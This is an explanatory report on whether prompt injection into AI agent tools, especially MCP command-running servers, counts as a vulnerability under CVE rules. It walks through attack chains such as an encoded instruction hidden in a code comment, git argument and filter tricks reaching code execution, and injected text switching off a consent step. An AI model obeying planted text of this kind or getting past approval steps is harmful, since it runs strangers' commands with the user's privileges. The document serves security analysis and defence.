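# Whether injection into tools built to execute commands counts as a vulnerability

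## What a tool call is, and why its arguments are in dispute

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model acts by calling tools, which are functions that read a file, query a database, send a message or run a command. The model decides when to call a tool and fills in the values the tool needs, known as the tool-call arguments. It does this after reading web pages, emails, source code and other material that strangers may have written, so a stranger's text can influence what a tool does on someone else's computer.

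Security researchers reported many such cases to software makers in 2025 and 2026. Some makers fixed the tool and published a warning. Others closed the report on the grounds that the tool had worked as intended, often when the tool's whole purpose was to run commands or code. Many of the reports concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools that Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

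### One call, from request to result

Suppose a developer has downloaded a stranger's code project and asks an AI coding assistant to summarise it. The assistant connects to a tool server, a program that offers tools and often runs on the developer's own machine. The server then sends a list of its tools, with a name, a description and a schema for each. The schema lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The assistant's model receives this list along with the developer's request.

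To summarise the project, the model calls a file-reading tool, which adds the contents of the stranger's files to the model's context, the text from which it produces its next output. The context now holds the request, the tool descriptions and the stranger's files in one sequence. The model then picks another tool and writes its arguments as structured data, such as a path or a search pattern, without anyone typing them. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled" for this reason.

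At this point the application may show the call to the developer and wait for approval. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but does not require it. The application then sends the call to the server, which carries it out. The Model Context Protocol security guidance warns that a local server runs with the same privileges as the application that connects to it. These are usually the developer's own privileges, so the server can generally read any files and passwords the developer can. The call's result goes back into the model's context, where it may prompt another call.

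Snyk Labs' *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) documented this sequence with real software. The target was aws-mcp-server, a tool server that lets an assistant run the command-line program for Amazon's cloud services. The researchers hid an encoded instruction in a comment in a code file. A developer using the AI code editor Cursor referred to that file in a prompt and later asked for a list of storage buckets. The model wrote the ordinary listing command and appended the researchers' command. Cursor asked for approval, but the call began exactly as the developer would expect.

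The attack required the developer to point the assistant at the poisoned file; cloning the project was not enough. Even so, it shows that an outsider can reach a server that accepts no network connections, because the outsider's text can get there through the model.

### Vulnerabilities, boundaries and injected prompts

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". Plenty of software is dangerous without being vulnerable. For example, a program that deletes files when its owner tells it to violates no policy. If it deletes them at a stranger's request, it probably does violate one, but confirming that requires knowing the policy, and people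 can easily disagree about what an implicit policy is.

Makers can leave less room for dispute by publishing a threat model, which describes the attackers and attacks a product is meant to withstand. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, wrote that a threat model serves to identify the threats that concern the designers and to rule others explicitly out of scope. Makers rely on the second purpose when they reject a report as out of scope.

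A trust boundary is where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. *CWE-501*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. Validation lets data cross that line. A command that a person types into their own terminal crosses no such boundary, because that person also has the authority to run it. A command supplied by a model may reflect the user's wish, the model's own mistake or a paragraph on a stranger's web page, and the server receives the same structured data in all three cases.

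Developers often draw the line between trusted and untrusted data in the wrong place. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that 92.3% of the tools it examined did not sanitise outside data before it reached the model. Their code appears to treat any valid reply from an online service as safe, even when the reply contains text that an outsider wrote.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material that the model reads, and the model follows it as though it were an instruction. Security writers call this indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no access to the AI system and only leaves the text where the system will find it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a sentence hidden in a CV that tells a recruiter's AI to approve the candidate.

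That article's title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which a value typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the value separately, so the database engine never interprets the value as a command. David C argued that language models have no equivalent defence, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in it separates instructions from data. Training and filtering make an attack less likely to succeed but do not rule it out. In June 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported the same judgement from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance.

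### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

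The customer lacked the authority to do this, but the compiler had it for a different purpose. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf. Hardy found it hard to say who was to blame. The compiler could not refuse to write into other directories, because customers had good reasons to want that. Refusing to write to the billing file would not have been enough, because other files were sensitive too. The code had been correct until the compiler gained the extra permission. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. With capabilities, a customer's request could draw only on the customer's own authority.

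An agent fits the pattern well because it holds the user's authority and takes in text from both the user and strangers. A command runner written for a person at a keyboard also resembles the compiler, in that its code may not have changed when a model became able to call it.

The fix for Hardy's compiler does not work for a language model. The compiler wrote statistics in one part of its code and debugging output in another, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model receives the user's words and a stranger's words in a single stream. David C therefore called language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advised designers to assume that an injected prompt can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the tools could do.

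The term "confused deputy" has since acquired narrower senses. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* uses it only for a product that passes a request to an outside party without sufficiently preserving the request's source. The MCP security guidance uses it for a particular flaw in login procedures. Hardy's broader sense is the one that matters in disputes over tool calls.

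### Three tools and one planted text

The developer's computer might have a tool server with three tools, all of which run with the developer's privileges. The first, run_command, executes any shell command it receives. The second, show_changes, takes the name of a version of a code project and shows how that version differs from the current one. The third, find_files, takes a pattern and lists the files whose names match.

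A stranger has planted a paragraph in the downloaded project. It tells any AI assistant that the project makes no sense until a certain program in the folder has run, and it explains what to write in each tool's argument to run it. This example assumes that the model is deceived and follows the instructions.

With run_command, the model fills in a command that starts the program. The server passes the command to the shell, the part of the system that interprets typed commands, and the stranger's program runs. Every component has worked as described. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to "validate all tool inputs", but this helps little here because a harmful command is as well formed as a useful one. To tell them apart, the server would need information about who originated the command, which the command itself does not contain.

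The show_changes tool builds a shell command from the name of a comparison program followed by whatever version name it receives. Shells treat certain characters as the end of one command and the start of the next. The planted text gets the model to supply a "version name" that contains such a character and then a second command. The shell runs the comparison and then the stranger's command. This is command injection, in which input makes a program run a command that its developer did not mean to allow. The usual fix is to bypass the shell and pass the comparison program its arguments as separate items.

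find_files was written with that precaution, and no shell is involved. But many command-line programs read a value that begins with a hyphen as an option, a setting that changes what the program does. Some search programs have an option that starts another program. The planted text gets the model to supply such an option in place of a pattern, which is called argument injection. MITRE's *CWE-88* illustrates it with a file-listing script that rejects every character with a special meaning to the shell but still accepts a name beginning with a hyphen, which lets an attacker list every subfolder as well. The fix for argument injection is to reject values that begin with a hyphen, or to insert a marker after which the program treats everything as data.

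The stranger's program has now run three times with the same privileges, so the harm is the same. But the developer agreed to something different with each tool. Anyone who installs run_command knows it runs commands, whereas a developer who installs show_changes has agreed only to a viewer, and may sensibly have let the assistant use it without asking for approval each time.

A general execution tool, like run_command, has the stated job of running whatever command or code it receives. A narrow tool's stated job is one limited task, even if it runs a command internally to do it. A tool's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. The vulnerable tool in aws-mcp-server was called execute_command, but it was meant to accept only commands for Amazon's program. Its code checked that each command began with that program's name but didn't adequately check the rest, which made it vulnerable. The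 maintainer finished fixing the flaw two days after Snyk Labs reported it.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) places the two failures in that case in different components: the injected prompt shaped the call, and the command injection happened in the server. With run_command, only the model fails, and the server's author has no code to correct.

Standard definitions do not settle whether that still counts as a vulnerability. MITRE's *CWE-77* defines command injection as failing to neutralise special characters that could alter the intended command, and run_command has no intended command to alter. A note in the same entry suggests that a feature which accepts an entire command "might be better regarded as an authorization problem". Yet MITRE's *CWE-78*, which covers operating-system commands, includes a subtype of injection in which a program passes on a whole command from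 outside. In MITRE's account, the programmer's mistake is overlooking a route by which untrusted parties could reach a function never meant for them. A model that reads strangers' text looks very much like such a route. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, goes further and counts any unvalidated model output that reaches a shell as command injection, which would make run_command vulnerable by design.

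Maintainers who reject injection reports argue that running a command is not a flaw in a tool built to do so, and that the person who installed the tool accepted the risk. Researchers reply that the tool's arguments no longer come only from that person, so there is now a trust boundary where the maker has put no check.

### What a rejected report costs

A finder normally reports the problem privately to the maker. If the maker accepts it, an advisory usually follows, describing the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. The vulnerability may also receive an identifier in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The flaw in aws-mcp-server, for example, is CVE-2025-5277. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, assign these identifiers. Many CNAs are software makers that handle their own products, so the company that receives a report is often also the first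 to decide whether the problem deserves an identifier, under rules that leave it some judgement. Some makers also run a bug bounty programme, which pays finders for reports that meet its terms.

When a maker rejects a report, the finder usually loses the payment and may lose the public credit that an advisory brings. Users lose the identifier, which, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, "enables automation" and lets different parties confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. A company that scans its computers for known vulnerabilities will get no match for a problem that has no CVE entry. The finder may well publish the method anyway, leaving users with a public description of the attack and no corrected version to install.

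## How CVE rules treat features that run code: PostgreSQL, Ray and LangChain

A problem can still get a CVE identifier after the product's maker closes the report as "working as intended." The CVE Program's current rules for CNAs, version 4.2.0, took effect on August 25, 2026. In these rules, MUST marks a duty, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY a choice. Most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability use SHOULD or MAY, so two CNAs can follow them in good faith and reach opposite answers about the same feature.

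Well before the current disputes over tool calls, the CVE catalogue listed a feature from each of PostgreSQL, Ray and LangChain that ran code on request. Two of the three were listed over their makers' objections.

### Who decides

The CNA whose scope fits best, often the product's maker, gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier. If the problem is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. The Root must make its own determination and, if it finds a vulnerability, direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. If a maker announces in advance that it won't assign identifiers for some kind of problem, that also counts as a refusal.

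Getting an identifier is harder while the finder's report is still private, because the finder must open a formal dispute if the maker's CNA has determined that no vulnerability exists. Version 4.1.0 of the CVE rules, adopted in May 2025, required a dispute even when the maker agreed that the flaw was real but chose not to assign an identifier. Version 4.2.0 dropped the requirement in that case. A requester that is itself a CNA with suitable scope may now assign the identifier directly, or ask a CNA of last resort to do it.

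The change does not help someone whose report came back as "working as intended", because the maker denies the flaw. Publishing the method moves the case to a Root, so having two procedures gives that person an incentive to publish, though the programme probably did not intend this.

Many tool servers come from individuals or small teams that are not CNAs. Someone who finds a flaw in one can request a CVE identifier directly from MITRE, a CNA of last resort, if the supplier is unwilling to request one or does not answer. MITRE accepts the request only if it considers the claim valid under the rules. Security companies such as VulnCheck and VulDB are also CNAs and assign identifiers for other people's software. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* describes growing overlap between CNAs' scopes as a natural result of recruiting nearly 500 of them.

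The rules slightly favour assigning an identifier. If a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but the rules don't include the same instruction for cases where a supplier determines that there is none. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should still assign an identifier, so that people can use it to discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. In January 2026 the CVE Board, which governs the programme, discussed a case in which a vendor's CNA and a CNA acting for a researcher disagreed about whether a vulnerability existed. MITRE put the two in contact, and the researcher's side published the record.

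### How the rules handle intended behaviour

The CVE rules' section on determining vulnerabilities has no exemption for features that work as designed, so a maker who argues that such a feature is not a vulnerability has to rely on other provisions. Under the most useful one, behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The rules list an increase in an attacker's access as one example of an impact. If everyone who can reach a command-running feature can already run commands on that machine, using the feature gives them no new access. The argument fails once someone with less authority can reach the feature.

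Default settings can also count as vulnerabilities, and version 4.2.0 changed the rules on them most. Under the 2025 version, insecure defaults should count, but well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to the defaults should not. The 2026 version keeps both rules and adds that a default should count if it enables direct exploitation or produces surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. But CNAs may excuse a default that is "consistently well-documented and widely-known".

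If a developer turns off an agent's default requirement for approval before each command, and an injected prompt then runs a program, the maker can blame the developer's change. When the product ships with approvals off, the maker has only the weaker argument that everyone knows about the default. The CVE programme warns that decisions about defaults are complicated and may attract more disputes than others.

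Version 4.2.0 also rewrote the rule on bypassing filters. Under version 4.1.0, a detection bypass was not normally a vulnerability, but the rule named an exception for a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern" and fails. The new version drops that example and says CNAs should disregard bypasses of "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation unless, for instance, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A model trained to spot injected prompts is clearly an imperfect detector. A list of forbidden commands is harder to classify. Its maker can call it a best-effort filter, while a finder can reply that it is fundamentally ineffective because it could never stop a determined shell user. An approval step seems to fall outside the rule, since it does not try to detect anything.

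Under the CVE rules, exposure to a physical attack should not count as a vulnerability unless "a specific security feature, supported claim, or policy" defends the product against that attack. For example, if a maker promises that a device will erase its data after several failed logins, a way to get around the erasure is a vulnerability. The rule covers only physical attacks, but makers and researchers can apply the same reasoning to a sandbox or an approval prompt.

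Researchers can also cite the provision that lets CNAs treat "sociotechnical and other changes over time" as creating new vulnerabilities. Its examples are cryptographic algorithms that faster computers made insecure and protocols that became unacceptable as attitudes to unencrypted traffic changed. The examples do not include agents, but this is the closest the rules come to the claim that a command runner became unsafe when a model began to fill in its arguments. The rules also forbid CNAs to decide solely on the type of technology, and they list artificial intelligence as one of the types.

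### One identifier or many

Rule 4.2.14, which has the same number and wording in both versions, applies when a product has a vulnerability because it uses another product's functionality or specification. If "there is a secure way of using the functionality or specification", a CNA must assign an identifier to each known vulnerable implementation; otherwise, it must assign a single identifier. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate identifiers.

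The shell flaw in show_changes, the viewer tool from the earlier example, has a known fix. The tool could have been written securely, so it would get its own CVE identifier, as would every other tool whose author made the same mistake in new code. If a specification left implementers no safe choice, one identifier would cover the whole problem.

The rule only determines how many identifiers to assign once someone has established that there is a vulnerability. It also leaves "secure way" undefined, so a maker and a finder can disagree about whether a warning to sanitise all input amounts to one. This ambiguity matters in the dispute between OX Security and Anthropic over the command that starts an MCP server, because many separate products build on the same mechanism.

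### What "disputed" and "rejected" mean

A CVE record is either reserved, published or rejected. A rejected record is one a CNA has withdrawn, commonly because it determined that no vulnerability existed or because the identifier duplicated another. "Disputed" is a tag on a record that remains published. Whoever adds the tag must explain the disagreement in the record, and programme members that display the record must show both. In *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the programme's podcast We Speak CVE, board members said that a disputed tag can be temporary or indefinite.

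The CVE Program acknowledged in an older guide, *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, that one person's vulnerability may be "another person's intended functionality". When an authoritative source contested a record, the programme put "DISPUTED" at the start of the description and a note explaining why at the end.

Anyone who disagrees with a determination may dispute it, though the programme recommends that CNAs first try to settle the matter informally. Under the first version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, the CNA considered the objection and could update the record. A party still unhappy could escalate to the next level of Roots and eventually to the Council of Roots. If the objection was valid but the CNA would not change the record, a CNA of last resort tagged it as disputed. VulDB's *CNA Rules* dates the second version of the policy to 2 July 2025. MITRE says disputes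 are more common after publication than before.

At its October meeting, the CVE Board (2025) considered what to do with permanently disputed records. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision. Others thought it more valuable for the record to present both views so that users could judge for their own circumstances. A working group was assigned to list all the open disputes.

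### PostgreSQL: the command comes from an administrator

PostgreSQL is a widely used open-source database. Its COPY command moves data between tables and files. Since version 9.3, COPY can also run a shell command on the database server and exchange data with the program it starts. By default, only superusers, the accounts with full control of the database, could do this. Version 11 added a role that superusers can grant to let other users do it too.

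In March 2019 a security researcher published a method for running operating-system commands this way, and the feature received the identifier CVE-2019-9193. According to the CVE record, which covers PostgreSQL versions 9.3 to 11.2, privileged users can abuse the feature to run arbitrary commands.

The PostgreSQL security team replied in April with a statement titled *CVE-2019-9193: Not a Security Vulnerability*. The team argued that PostgreSQL has no security boundary between a database superuser and the operating-system account that runs the server. A superuser could already execute code in other ways, such as loading C functions, so the new form of COPY gave nobody additional power. The team added that the server refuses to run as the all-powerful root account, which limits the damage. It advised users never to give superuser rights to remote or otherwise untrusted people.

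The record stayed in the catalogue, marked as disputed, with a note that the feature works as intended. The project's argument is convincing for the case it addresses, because the person supplying the command already has the right to run it.

Criminals have still used the feature. In December 2020 Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, described PGMiner, a network of hijacked machines that guessed the password of the default administrator account and then used COPY to install cryptocurrency-mining software. The password gave the attackers superuser authority, and COPY was a convenient way to use it.

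A more difficult case is a web application that connects to its database as a superuser and has an SQL injection flaw. A visitor with no database account can then run commands on the server. The developer can use PostgreSQL securely here by fixing the query and connecting with fewer rights, so under rule 4.2.14 the identifier belongs to the web application. An agent with a general execution tool resembles that application because it also passes a stranger's text to something with much greater authority. But the agent's developer has no fix as reliable as correcting the query.

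### Ray: the command comes from anyone on the network

Ray is an open-source framework from Anyscale that spreads computing work, such as training a model, across a cluster of machines. To start a job, a user sends a request containing the command to run, and Ray runs it on the cluster. In 2023, the interface that received these requests did not check who sent them.

Security companies reported several flaws in Ray that year. Anyscale treated some as ordinary bugs to fix but disputed CVE-2023-48022, which covers the job submission interface. It said the lack of authentication was a long-standing design decision based on Ray's security boundary. Ray's documentation told operators to run clusters only inside a strictly controlled network, and anyone who could reach the interface counted as a trusted user. The CVE record is tagged as disputed and includes a note stating Anyscale's position.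 The company still said it planned to add authentication later as an extra layer of defence.

In March 2024 the security company Oligo published *ShadowRay*, a report on attacks against Ray clusters that operators had left open to the internet. The attackers had been submitting jobs for about seven months. They stole passwords and access tokens and used the clusters' processors to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo argued that, because of the dispute, some scanning tools did not flag the problem and many operators did not know they were exposed.

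Anyscale's account of the boundary was accurate, and the attacks happened because operators ignored it. But Ray's attackers, unlike PostgreSQL's, did not need a password to run commands. The current rules on defaults do not clearly support either side. An interface that runs commands for any caller looks like a default that "enables direct exploitation", which CNAs should treat as a vulnerability. However, Anyscale had documented the behaviour, and CNAs may excuse a default that is both well documented and widely known, though the attacks are some evidence that this one was not widely known.

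Ray 2.52, released in November 2025, added token authentication, which operators had to switch on. The same release fixed CVE-2025-62593, which Ray's maintainers accepted as a vulnerability even though it involved the same ability to submit jobs. When a developer running Ray on a personal machine visits a malicious web page, the page uses the developer's browser to send a job to Ray. As in the aws-mcp-server attack, the outsider reaches a local program through the user's own software. Ray already had a check meant to reject requests from browsers, but the attack got past it. So the maintainers had already tried to keep this attacker out, whereas they had made operators responsible for securing clusters on an open network.

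The CVE Program's later *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for AI companies whose models find vulnerabilities in large numbers. Participants must not assign an identifier merely because untrusted input could technically reach a flaw in some installation, if that installation is "unsupported or lacks meaningful real-world security relevance". In the first Ray dispute, Anyscale did not support clusters open to the internet, so a literal reading of this instruction would have kept CVE-2023-48022 out of the catalogue, even though the attacks had real-world consequences. The instruction applies only to the pilot's participants and does not change the general rules.

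### LangChain: the command comes from the model

LangChain is an open-source framework for building applications on language models. Its early versions offered "chains", ready-made sequences of steps that developers could add to their applications. One of them, LLMMathChain, handled arithmetic, which language models of the time did badly. The model translated a user's ordinary-language question into Python code, and the chain executed the code and returned the answer.

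The user had no direct access to Python, but could write a question that led the model to produce code the user had chosen. CVE-2023-29374, published in April 2023, describes this as prompt injection that leads to arbitrary code execution in LangChain versions up to 0.0.131. PostgreSQL's argument would not have worked here, because someone allowed to ask an application to do a calculation could take control of the server it ran on, which is a clear increase in access.

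LangChain replaced the general Python call with numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions. This made the chain's tool much narrower, but numexpr's evaluation function could still execute code in the versions then in use, which led to CVE-2023-39631.

Another component, PALChain, shows the limits of filtering more clearly. It asked the model to write a short program to solve a reasoning problem, then ran the program. After CVE-2023-36258, LangChain added checks for dangerous operations in the generated code. CVE-2023-44467 recorded a way around those checks, and CVE-2024-27444 recorded further ways around the improved checks. The defect in the next record in the series, CVE-2024-38459, was that LangChain's experimental package gave access to a Python interpreter "without an opt-in step". The complaint was now that a developer had not explicitly agreed to run model-written code,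 rather than that the filter was imperfect.

The rules allow a new identifier when an incomplete fix leaves a product insecure, so a sequence like this is legitimate. The sequence also suggests that no patch would have solved the problem. PALChain needed to run real programs to be useful, and Python is so flexible that a maker who checks code for forbidden operations can expect someone to find a way around the checks.

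CVE entries cover even tools that are openly meant to run code. CVE-2023-39659 lists the execution of a crafted script by PythonAstREPLTool as a flaw in LangChain, although the tool's purpose is to execute whatever Python it receives.

LangChain eventually changed its security promises. In 2023 it began moving the riskiest chains into a separate experimental package and warned developers to run such code in a sandbox. It later excluded that package from its bug bounty. It also excluded the tools in its main packages, on the grounds that tools act on the real world and developers are responsible for securing them. LangChain advised developers to assume that a model may use its access in any way its permissions allow.

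That puts LangChain close to Anyscale's position that whoever deploys the software is responsible. But the early LangChain CVE records are published without a disputed tag, and the project fixed the flaws they describe.

The source of the command also changed. In PostgreSQL it was assumed to be an administrator, and in Ray a trusted colleague on a private network. That person or their own program wrote the command, whereas in LangChain the model wrote it. The attacker in these early records was generally the application's own user, who typed input that attacked the application's operator. When an agent reads a stranger's document, the user is the victim and may never see the text that caused the damage.

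### What the CVE AI Working Group has said

The CVE Program set up a working group on these questions, which began work in August 2024, according to *No CVE No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. Zafran reports that one of the group's early conclusions was that a prompt injection can receive an identifier if it produces a classic security weakness, such as exposure of personal data or access to hidden functionality, but generally should not if it essentially amounts to getting past a detection mechanism.

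This works well at the extremes. Talking a chatbot into using forbidden language defeats an imperfect filter, while an injected prompt that exploits the shell flaw in show_changes takes advantage of a weakness any security engineer would recognise. Injection into run_command has a serious consequence, arbitrary execution, but no separate coding mistake behind it. It is unclear from Zafran's summary whether that consequence is enough to make it a vulnerability.

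In January 2025, the group was drafting fuller guidance to clarify the programme's position, and members wanted to explain the reasoning publicly before issuing anything formal, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). Later board minutes mention a first draft of an "AI Playbook" and a proposal for AI tags on CVE records, both due for review that May.

By October 2025 the Board was discussing a draft for organisations that release AI-enabled products. The draft was meant to clarify when problems such as prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files deserve identifiers. The group told the Board that most issues arise in the applications that use AI models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA has similarly argued that the real vulnerabilities are usually in the frameworks and applications around a model. Under this principle, an identifier would likely go to the agent or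 the tool server, but the principle does not help to choose between them.

No final version of the playbook appears to be public as of December 2026, and it is not among the six companion documents that the August 2026 rules list as ones that may help CNAs interpret them. At another meeting, the CVE Board referred a related topic to the group after members had suggested that records show validation status and dispute status separately.

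Meanwhile, the volume of reports has grown. At the CVE Program's (2026) July forum on AI-enabled discovery, some participants complained of more "findings that ignore product trust or threat models". A maker who receives many such reports has good reason to reject them quickly, but a valid report about an agent's tools can look very similar to them at first glance.

### How CNAs use CWE-1427

CVE records normally identify the type of weakness by its entry in MITRE's CWE catalogue. Cisco describes the July 2024 release of one such entry, CWE-1426, which covers software that fails to validate an AI model's output. The same release added an example to the command injection entry, showing how an attacker can manipulate a model's output to inject commands. A later entry, CWE-1427, covers the text that goes into the model.

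CWE lists "prompt injection" as an alternative name for its entry *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The entry covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. CWE classes it as a kind of command injection. In a note to CNAs, CWE says another entry may fit better when the prompt contains third-party material that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Most attacks on agents are of this kind, so this entry may be the wrong label for them.

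CNAs have not paid much attention to the warning. One public listing of CWE data showed 19 CVE records citing the entry by mid-October 2026, and another listing showed 29 a month later. They are a mixed group. One concerns an assistant that reveals its hidden instructions. Another concerns search order hijacking in a Johnson Controls installer, a flaw that normally involves tricking a program into loading the wrong file and has no obvious connection with language models. Readers can infer little from the label about whether a record concerns a tool's design or a coding error.

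Some makers have assigned CVE identifiers to their own products. In August 2026, Amazon assigned CVE-2026-78379 to a flaw in a library of tools for its Strands agent framework. One of the tools, python_repl, exists to run Python code and normally asks a person for consent first. A crafted prompt could make the model call python_repl through a second tool and add an argument that switched off the consent step. Amazon rated the flaw critical. It fixed the failure of the consent step, since running the same code with a person's consent would not have been a vulnerability.

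MoviePilot, an open-source media manager, had a similar weakness, CVE-2026-77931. Its command tool checked for dangerous commands but skipped the check when an argument called confirm_dangerous was true. Because the model filled in the arguments, text on a web page could cause it to set confirm_dangerous to true itself.

VulnCheck has gone further and assigned CVEs to tools that had no such limit. CVE-2026-114107 covers Vibe-Trading, an agent whose shell tools ran, with root privileges, whatever commands the model produced after reading documents or web pages. The record lists the lack of an allowlist or approval step as part of the problem. CVE-2026-109440 lists the same problem in LangAlpha. That agent ran its code inside a sandbox, but the sandbox also held secrets that an attacker could steal. Both records have a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. Vibe-Trading's maintainers published an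 advisory and a corrected version, but the LangAlpha record lists neither.

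## Tool servers that wrap a single command: the reports that were accepted

Most accepted reports about tool servers are easier to judge than those against Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha because the tools have narrow jobs, such as comparing two versions of a file or tapping the screen of a simulated phone. A value from the model makes the tool do something outside its job, and the maintainer can fix the server's code without first deciding who is responsible for the planted text.

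### Anthropic's git server

Git is a program that records successive versions of the files in a project folder, called a repository. Anthropic published mcp-server-git as an example of how to give a model access to git through MCP. Its tools included git_init, which created a repository; git_add, which marked files for the next saved version; git_diff, which showed changes; and git_checkout, which switched to another version. Whoever installed the server could use the --repository setting at startup to name the one repository it should work on.

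Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws that the security start-up's researchers found by reading the source code. In the simplest, which became CVE-2025-68145, the --repository setting did not limit later calls, and the server opened whatever repository the model named in a call's path argument. The advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), confirms that the setting was meant to restrict the server to one path. The corrected version follows any file-system shortcuts in the allowed and requested paths, then refuses a request that falls outside the allowed repository.

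CVE-2025-68143 concerns git_init, which could turn any folder the server could reach into a repository. The other tools needed an existing repository, so they could not access an ordinary folder of private keys. An attacker could have the model run git_init on that folder and then use the other tools to read its contents into the model's context. The researchers could also remove a file from its folder by committing it to one branch and switching back to another, although git kept a copy. The maintainers removed the tool in version 2025.9.25 instead of trying to filter paths, because the server "is intended to operate on existing repositories only", according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025).

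In the third flaw, CVE-2025-68144, git_diff and git_checkout passed the model's value straight to git, which allowed argument injection, as in the earlier find_files example. One of git's options writes the comparison to a file. Planted text could lead the model to supply that option with the name of one of the user's files, which git would overwrite, usually leaving it empty. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) describes a fix in which the server rejects values that begin with a hyphen, then uses git to check that the value refers to a real version. Researchers later found the same kind of mistake in the file search tool of Google's Antigravity editor.

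The researchers also ran a program of their choice, but this required a second tool that could write files, such as Anthropic's filesystem server or the one built into a code editor. They first tried git's hooks, which are scripts that git runs at set moments. Hooks must be marked as executable, and the file-writing tools could not do that. The researchers then turned to git's filters, which don't have this requirement. A filter is a shell command, named in a repository's configuration, that git runs when someone marks a file for saving. They used git_init to create a repository where the second tool could write, wrote the configuration with that tool, and called git_add to run the command.

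Every tool in that chain worked as documented. Git's filters still work as designed, and removing git_init only limits where a new repository can appear. Cyata wrote that the flaws work on any configuration "out of the box", which is true of each of the three flaws on its own but not of the code execution.

### How prompt injection figured in the git reports

Cyata presented prompt injection as the method of attack. An attacker could plant text in a project's README file, in a bug report or on a web page, without touching the victim's machine. The advisories don't mention this and instead describe "user-controlled arguments" and missing checks, which are faults no matter who chooses the argument. The maintainers could therefore accept the reports without conceding that a model's susceptibility to prompt injection was a defect in their server.

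MITRE's official record, *mcp-server-git argument injection* (2025), rates CVE-2025-68144 at 6.3 out of 10. The score assumes an outside attacker who works over a network, holds no privileges and needs only passive involvement from the user. A server that an application starts on a developer's own computer has no obvious attacker of that kind unless a stranger's text can reach it through the model.

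Cyata reported the unchecked path and the git_init problem to Anthropic on June 24, 2025, through HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies. The report came back the next day marked "informative", a label for reports that call for no fix. On July 6 the researchers sent a second report with the git_diff flaw and the code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on July 24 and accepted it on September 10. The three identifiers followed on December 17.

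Two of the three flaws were therefore in the report that Anthropic first set aside, and one of those was a restriction that plainly did not work. The code was the same in July as in June, but the researchers could now demonstrate more serious damage. The first report showed private files entering the model's context, which harms the user only if something then sends them elsewhere. The second showed an attacker destroying files and running programs. If that explains why Anthropic changed its response, the researchers had to show a serious consequence as well as a failed restriction.

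GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists another flaw that remained after these fixes, which the maintainers corrected in version 2026.1.14. The server now checked which repository a call referred to, but git_add still accepted paths to files outside it. The underlying Python library did not enforce the boundary, so a private file from elsewhere on the computer could end up among the project's saved files.

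### Argument injection or shell injection

Some later accounts describe CVE-2025-68144 differently. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) gives the root cause as "unsanitized shell execution" and prints an example in which a shell would run a second command. The official record and GitLab's copy of the advisory both classify the flaw as CWE-88, argument injection, and the source code supports this. The server called git through a Python library and passed the model's value as a separate argument. No shell read the value, so a semicolon in it had no special meaning, and git would have treated the whole example as the name of an output file.

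Calling the flaw "command injection" is defensible, because MITRE's catalogue treats argument injection as a more specific kind of it. But He and colleagues conclude from the case that tools should use programming interfaces that avoid the shell. The git server already did that and was still vulnerable, because it did not check the value itself. He and colleagues also wrongly attribute CVE-2025-68145 to a boundary check that unusual paths could bypass, when the server had no check at all.

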